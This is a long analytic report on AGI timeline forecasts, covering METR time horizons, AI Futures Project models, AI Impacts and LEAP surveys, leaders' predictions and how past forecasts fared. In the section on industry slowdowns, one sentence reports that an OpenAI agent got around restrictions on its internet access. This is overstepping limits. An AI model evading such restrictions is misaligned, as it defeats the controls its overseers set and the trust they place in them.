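The last method uses the group's existing AI Futures Model, which simulates how automation changes the pace of research. The forecasters ran it with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates were later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the runs that remained.

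Filtering is a sensible way to update a model, but here it leaves few runs. Even with the settings of the group's most aggressive forecaster, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new forecast therefore relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, so the model's structure may be wrong, not only its settings. The group acknowledges this and offers several possible explanations but reaches no firm conclusion. It also published quickly and says there may be modeling errors, though it thinks they are very unlikely to change the main result.

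The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence for their dates than it seems. The extrapolations from labor uplift and automation levels use AI companies' data about their own staff and models, and METR's estimate influences several of the others. If Anthropic's recent gains are partly temporary, most of these dates are too early.

The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Updating a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but swings of several years within one year suggest that the uncertainty is wider than the 2027 dates imply.

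### Success on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong trend. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents complete real internal research tasks. From these, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

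This is the best evidence against the early dates, because it concerns the work that AI would have to take over. But the 80% success threshold makes the gap look as wide as possible. If one real task in five failed for reasons unrelated to its length, such as unclear instructions or a broken tool, no agent could exceed 80% at any length, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures, but the result still depends on how many he assumed.

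The figures at lower success rates are less discouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months.

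The October results put OpenAI's 50% horizon at between two and three hours, at least five times shorter than METR's figure for Mythos Preview. Part of that gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A difference in starting level also affects a forecast less than a difference in growth rate. With a doubling every four months, even a 33-fold gap delays a forecast by only about 20 months. If AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay gets longer every year, but a few months of data from OpenAI are not enough to show whether it is.

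OpenAI also found large differences between kinds of work, which an average horizon hides. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

AI can speed up progress without causing an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each generation of AI produces the next one faster still. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR modeled what would make such a loop self-sustaining. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and considers how much METR's findings strengthen each one.

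1. Better AI does more research work. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in useful labor.
2. More research work adds up to more total research effort. He thinks this link is somewhat stronger than he believed, but shortages of computing power could still weaken it.
3. More research effort produces better AI. Here he moved only a little.

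The loop accelerates only if its three links together turn each improvement into a larger one. Suppose one unit of improvement leads, after a full trip round the loop, to another half unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total comes to two units, a useful boost that fades out. If each improvement instead led to a larger one, the improvements would keep growing until something else ran short. METR's measurements at Anthropic show that AI has raised the pace, but we can't tell from them which case applies.

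Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. Researchers test new ideas by training models, so a company whose AI produces a thousand good ideas a day can't make full use of them if its chips can test only ten. Some economists had argued that research labor and computing power are such poor substitutes that more of one would hardly help without more of the other. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest version of that view. A bottleneck could still appear later, once AI has produced most of the ideas that take little computing power to test.

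METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its view changed several times during the study. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate much beyond 2030, since that would cost trillions of dollars. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. That can be true even if training compute grew no faster at Anthropic, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. To the extent that they are right, progress will slow when growth in spending slows.

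Davidson thinks an explosion is possible but far from inevitable. He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project, which used his toy model. Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects progress to become two or three times as fast once AI fully automates AI research.

Companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

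Pauses of a few weeks barely change the extrapolations, because they delay a forecast by about as long as they last. A year-long halt across the industry would move most of the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates to 2028, which is why the group attaches its condition about a deliberate slowdown. METR's study shows no sign that shorter interruptions at Anthropic slowed the company's progress, since the estimated pace for a period that included them was still about twice the earlier rate.

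## What researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect

Unlike people who extrapolate measured trends, survey respondents can also draw on what they know about work that no test covers, but they rarely explain how they arrived at a date. Their dates for human-level machines range from "already" to the end of this century. Much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded, when they were asked and who answered them, but some of it is real disagreement.

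### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the first two surveys went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added researchers who had published at three more conferences and in a journal. The table gives the years by which respondents together saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. FAOL means the same for every occupation.

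| Answers given | Responses (response rate) | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 45 | Over 60 years after HLMI | Over 105 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the newest figures, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with a one-hour time horizon. By the time the results came out, the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought before most of the progress that current forecasts rely on.

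The delay has already confused comparisons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, contrasts prediction markets and computing-based models, which center on the 2030s, with a survey estimate of 2047. That was the latest published survey estimate, but it dated from October 2023, so some of the contrast was between old opinions and new ones.

The share of researchers who reply has fallen each time. For the last round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analyzed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 the survey team found that most groups it could compare had replied at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less likely, but people who think a lot about human-level AI may still be keener to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers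 publish less and less at these conferences. These researchers would probably have given earlier dates.

### How thousands of answers become one date

In the 2023 survey round reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single year. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probabilities.

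The survey team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

F(t) is the probability that the milestone is reached within t years. It rises from zero toward one. k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) scales it so that it approaches one. Finally, the team averaged all the curves year by year. The published date is the year in which the average curve passes 50%.

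Averaging curves can give a very different result from averaging dates. Suppose three researchers are certain the machine will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2150 respectively. The average date is 2073, but the average curve passes 50% in 2040, because two of the three expect the machine to exist by then. A few people with extreme views therefore can't move the 50% year far.

AI Impacts acknowledges that both the fitting and the averaging involve several judgment calls. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If a researcher gives a 30% chance within 50 years and says nothing about later years, her 50% date comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. This affects HLMI only a little, but it matters more for FAOL, whose 50% date was 93 years away in 2023.

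The form of the question affects forecasts even for HLMI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined 50% date was 2040 among people asked for years and 2057 among those asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

Thirty-two specific tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their expected dates moved one year closer on average, though 11 moved further away. Over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT, the expected date for HLMI moved 12 years closer, or 13 with a later correction to the 2022 figure. Tasks expected within a few years had less room to move, but the difference still suggests that researchers changed their general impression of AI much more than their views of particular achievements.

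### Electricians and mathematicians

The dates researchers gave for individual tasks also show how they ranked physical and cognitive work. A task counted as feasible in the survey if one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, get a machine to do it, even if the lab would choose not to.

| Milestone | Kind | Wait for a 50% chance, from late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website from scratch | Cognitive | About 5 years or less |
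| Fold laundry | Physical | Less than 10 years |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | Cognitive | 12 years |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Physical | 17 years |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | Cognitive | 19 years |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | Cognitive | 22 years |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Cognitive | 27 years |

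In 2023 the researchers expected a robot electrician before an AI mathematician. This is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox would suggest, and mathematics has since turned out to be much easier for machines than electrical work. The forecast is limited evidence about manual work in general, because the list contains few physical tasks and a new house with open walls is about the easiest place to lay cable.

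### The gap between tasks and occupations

Respondents in December 2024 gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2042 (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) but every occupation only by 2098 (full automation of labor, or FAOL), although the two definitions are nearly equivalent. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 105 years in 2022 to 56. But in each of the last three rounds, FAOL was about four times as far away as HLMI, so the gap looks like a stable effect of the two questions rather than an accident of one sample.

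Different random groups answered the two questions, so individual researchers did not contradict themselves. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations but say they don't know the cause, and according to Portfolio it was still unclear in the newest round. The survey's data allow a rough check on some of these explanations.

When the survey asked for an example of a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. Construction and repair were not among the top five. Respondents may have thought of tasks as things done on a computer and of occupations as including physical work. That may explain some of the gap between their forecasts for the two, since healthcare involves plenty of physical work, but most of these respondents can't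 have had physical work in mind.

Another difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. To see how much this could explain, it helps to have a simple formula for the probability of reaching a milestone within t years when the 50% date is m years away:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This assumes the same chance every year. It reproduces the 10% dates that the 2023 survey published, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, so it is a reasonable approximation of the real curves. It gives FAOL about a 16% chance by 2047, the year in which HLMI reaches 50%. Disruption alone could cut 50% to 16% only if researchers thought there was about a two-in-three chance that a war or some other disaster would halt science before 2047, and hardly any of them can have believed that.

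The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first tends to make people give a later date, and the HLMI question included no such step. But switching between fixed years and fixed probabilities only doubled the wait for HLMI, so an order effect would have to be unusually strong to account for a fourfold difference.

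Some respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring that employers actually replace people, although the question ruled that out. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake, describing FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, so researchers hurrying through a questionnaire could have made it too.

Perhaps people also associate the word "occupation" with things that no list of tasks contains, such as being responsible for a result or knowing what to do when nobody has assigned anything. Current AI systems are weak at these, which may justify a later date, but it is hard to see how they could account for a delay of half a century. The job people most often named as the last to be automated was in computing and mathematics, yet the hardest cognitive tasks in the survey were forecast to be at most 27 years away. None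 of the survey's tasks explains why mathematicians would still be employed for 66 years after that.

Question order and misreading probably explain most of the gap, but nobody has tried asking the HLMI question after the list of jobs. Until somebody does, neither 2042 nor 2098 should be presented alone as "what AI researchers expect". AI Impacts suggests combining the two questions. With equal weights and the formula above, the combined chance for the 2024 answers reaches 50% in about 2058, or somewhat later if the real curves flatten out more slowly. That date isn't necessarily more accurate, but it doesn't depend on choosing one wording over the other.

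### Panels and polls from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel more recently, in April and May 2026. The survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, at the level of a professional in the top tenth. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

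The 2050 date applies only if AGI comes this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This figure is approximate because the two medians may belong to different people. The year with an even chance overall is therefore later than 2050, but the institute's published medians don't show how much later. The wording also makes the date a little later, because a majority of experts may take some time to agree that AGI has arrived.

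Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on the panel did in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect its milestones much sooner. At the end of July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the harder question, which includes the model car. About 1,800 people had forecast on one and 1,900 on the other. They can change their forecasts at any time, so the dates become outdated more slowly than a survey's. But the forecasters are self-selected. Their questions are also about when a system will pass four tests, which could happen long before machines can do every office job, so the LEAP and Metaculus dates could both be right.

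In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported on a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Commentators often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far off.

A later poll shows that some researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which makes 66% in all. Since 52% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough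 and that it already exists or will within five years.

With 103 respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by 10 points, and people who answer a news site's poll may not be typical researchers. The poll's definition was also looser than HLMI, since it only required machines to do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, at any cost. The poll suggests that opinion may have moved a long way since December 2024, but it can't replace a new round of the AI Impacts survey.

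### Named people with named dates

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast for AGI earlier twice in less than a year. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in an interview that October he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

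Hassabis uses "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, which is close to cognitive parity. In April he listed what was still missing: models don't keep learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they make elementary mistakes in reasoning. His new date assumes that researchers will solve all of these problems in about two years. He also acknowledged that he had used some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology seriously. He therefore had a purpose besides informing people when he gave his dates, but this is no reason to think he doesn't believe them.

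Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI. In an October 2024 essay he wrote about "powerful AI", which he defined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Such a system would not need a body, though it could control robots through a computer. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The 2026 date is the early end of a range, so it can't be compared with a median forecast, although news reports often treat the two alike.

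Both men run organizations that sell AI and need investors to believe in its future, which gives them a reason to predict early dates. That incentive doesn't explain Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, which would delay his own company's products if other companies took it up. Company leaders also see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their dates may reflect information that outsiders lack.

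Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, has estimated that AGI is about a decade away. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he objects when people leave out physical work. His definition requires robots that can do jobs such as an electrician's, so his date is closer to Hassabis' than it sounds. He made the estimate before the 2026 models came out.

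The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Marcus would lose if machines passed at least three of five tests, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Marcus has a reputation to protect and the company leaders have products to sell, but his bet is easier to settle than their forecasts because it specifies which tests would prove him wrong.

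### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Statements by a few famous people are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing a routine email to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. As in the AI Impacts surveys, they asked when AI could do the tasks, not when people would use it for them.

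| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| It will be able to by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (people with jobs) |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (people with jobs) |

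The two groups agree about today's AI but disagree about how fast it will change. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* infers from this that early access to models can't explain the gap, because access should also affect people's view of today's AI. But employees who watch one model after another improve learn mostly about the pace of change, so access could produce this gap. Self-selection would also produce it, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic. The staff also have a financial interest in the company's success.

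Whether people use AI explains part of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure is 96%. Expectations also vary by occupation. Americans in computing, engineering and science think AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular users among them say 40%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that people in skilled trades, production and transport gave the lowest shares. An electrician and a programmer may have the same view of AI but expect it to take over very different shares of their jobs.

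The comparison has some technical weaknesses. 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains that the public sample came from an opt-in online panel and was weighted to match the adult population, while the staff poll was unweighted. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the analysis excludes them. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. None of this could produce a gap of 52 points. Public opinion may also be shifting. When the polling firm repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

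The answers also differ sharply from those AI researchers gave a few years earlier. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a good machine-learning paper by 2042. Nine in ten of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to carry out a scientific study by 2027. The tasks are similar enough that the 15-year difference must come mainly from who answered and when.

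### Where the disagreement comes from

Some pairs of forecasts differ in only one respect, or nearly so, and comparing them shows roughly how much each source of disagreement matters.

| What differs | Comparison | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI researchers in December 2024, on tasks and on occupations | 56 years |
| Definition | Metaculus' easier and harder questions, July 2026 | About 4 years |
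| Date of asking | AI researchers on HLMI, 2022 and 2023 | 12 years |
| People asked | AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia and those who took it elsewhere, 2023 | 11 years |
| People asked | Anthropic staff and US adults on a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% and 39% |

The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the previous one, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion, so the 12-year difference mostly reflects researchers changing their minds. The 56-year difference is labeled a matter of definition, though the order of the questions probably explains a good part of it.

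Differences like these can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Karpathy's decade and Hassabis' two or three years are partly answers to different questions. The 2042 date for HLMI might be much earlier if AI Impacts asked again today.

The gap between the LEAP panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's is harder to explain. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That standard is at least as strict as LEAP's on skill, yet LEAP's median expert put AGI at 2050, even assuming it comes this century. The panel answered about six months earlier, before METR's study of Anthropic, and its definition adds a limit on cost, but neither difference is likely to account for more than 20 years. Both groups are well informed and have seen mostly the same benchmarks, but they expect different things to follow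 from them.

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders seem to disagree mainly about whether fast progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to the rest of cognitive work, and whether AI's help with AI research will keep increasing the pace. Some of this will be tested soon. Most of Anthropic's staff, who see AI at work every day, expect it to be able to carry out a publishable study by the end of 2027. If they are right, a median forecast of 2050 for AGI will be much harder to defend.

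## How earlier forecasts turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when machines would reach human level. The first forecasts were far too early. Many forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 about mathematics and programming have proved too late, while those about driverless cars and household robots have mostly been too early.

### Dartmouth, Simon and Turing

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955. They wanted ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzes the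 Dartmouth conference as one of five famous predictions. The proposal was more modest than its reputation, since an advance on a single problem would have been enough, but McCarthy and his colleagues badly misjudged the size of the job. Machines did not use language fluently until about 2020.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that "machines will be capable, within twenty years," of doing any work that a man can do. He was predicting that something close to HLMI, as it is now defined, would arrive by 1985. He and Allen Newell had already predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion.

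Simon had some evidence for his forecast, since he and Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic. He assumed that the same methods would work generally, but they failed outside closed domains such as logic and chess. Anyone who reasons from today's mathematical results to all cognitive work makes a similar assumption, though current systems can do far more kinds of task.

In 1950, Alan Turing expected that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. GPT-4.5 easily passed that mark in 2025, so his forecast was at most 25 years too early.

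These forecasts all erred in the same direction, which proves little. Machines haven't reached parity, so every parity forecast whose date has passed must have been too early, and this would be true even if machines reached parity next year. Forecasts that are too late can't be identified until machines reach parity.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts. If a forecaster mentioned only partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

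The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One cynical explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala rejected another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

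The study's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The study used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, where "expert authority" meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition instead of a model or argument. Some people, including Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that AI Impacts could find the error only because the data were public.

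Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, but the people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it. The same two explanations could apply to Anthropic's staff today. The data can't show which group was most accurate, because none has yet been proved right.

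The AI Impacts surveys now also put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 20 years away, the same suspicious range as earlier forecasts. But their predicted date has moved earlier with each survey, whereas it would move a year later every year if researchers always predicted 20 years. The researchers seem to be responding to events, though perhaps not by the right amount.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

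The first of those surveys, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), also asked about 32 narrow milestones that were nearer in time. At least 24 researchers answered on each milestone, and the researchers gave 20 of the 32 an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked them in February 2023, just before GPT-4 came out. He judged that AI had met 10 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the researchers had expected about 9. He also gave them a Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a forecast and the result:

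B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31.

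This result is respectable but not strong. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored about 0.21. The researchers therefore succeeded mainly in estimating how many milestones AI would meet, and showed only slight skill at predicting which ones. Levermore later changed his ruling on two milestones, one of them about the video game *StarCraft*, which worsened the researchers' score to 0.21.

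Nearly four more years of evidence are now available. In the tables below, each forecast is the year by which the researchers collectively gave the milestone a 50% chance of being met. The outcomes are judgments, because it is debatable whether several of the milestones have been met.

| Cognitive milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
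| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | On time or early | Frey counts translation among the tasks machine learning has reached |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Early | Levermore found coding ahead of the forecasts by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About three years early | OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced US history exam |
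| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early | DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Unsettled | OpenAI published hundreds of proofs in 2026, many of them still unchecked |

| Physical milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Evidence |
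|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late | In Rivière and Denain's 2026 review, robots were still far slower than people with items such as jeans |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Apparently late | Levermore found robotics behind the forecasts by 2023, and robots in 2026 could do only fragments of furniture assembly |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due, partly met | Driverless trucks began carrying freight on a Texas highway in 2025 |
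| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | About two years early | The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 |

The robot in Beijing averaged 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometer. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. However, the robot needed help after a collision, and nobody has staged the exact race in the survey.

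The tables suggest that researchers underestimated machines at desk work and overestimated them at handwork. Running doesn't fit a simple split between cognitive and physical tasks, but it does fit one between force and dexterity. Games are another exception, since Levermore found that AI had progressed at them more slowly than forecast.

The comparison is also biased toward finding early results in mathematics, because a milestone forecast for 2050 can already be early but can't yet be late, whereas one forecast for 2022 can be either. Among the milestones whose forecast dates have passed, AI reached the cognitive ones in the tables on time or a few years early, while robots are at least two to four years late with laundry and LEGO. That difference is real but much smaller than 25 years, and two tasks are a very small sample of manual work.

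### Eighteen months of underestimates

Newer forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares published forecasts, including Todd's own, with about 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours and is a member of the LEAP panel, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

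| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
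| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like one from 10% to 12%.

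The same few models produced the results in all five rows, so the forecasting errors are not independent. Anyone who expected capability growth to return to its old pace would have forecast too low on every row. Todd's review is therefore good evidence that forecasters misjudged one trend, but weaker evidence that they are always too cautious.

The forecasts were also more accurate on questions closer to ordinary life. Benchmark scores were a year or more ahead of the forecasts, while revenue was about half a year ahead. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high.

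Company leaders did well in this comparison. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. That error is minor for a short forecast, but 18 months of forecasts aren't enough to show how to correct a longer one. If leaders are usually about a year too early, Hassabis' forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029 becomes 2029 or 2030. If they underestimate the wait by up to a factor of three, it could become 2032 or later.

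### A famous problem, 28 years ahead of the median

The largest error was about mathematics. According to Todd, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the one about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion. Nobody has formally validated the solution, and Todd expects that doing so could take several years.

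If the solution is correct, something the median researcher expected to take about 29 years took less than two. Even if it is wrong, AI systems have solved other open problems with machine-checked proofs, so 2054 looks much too late.

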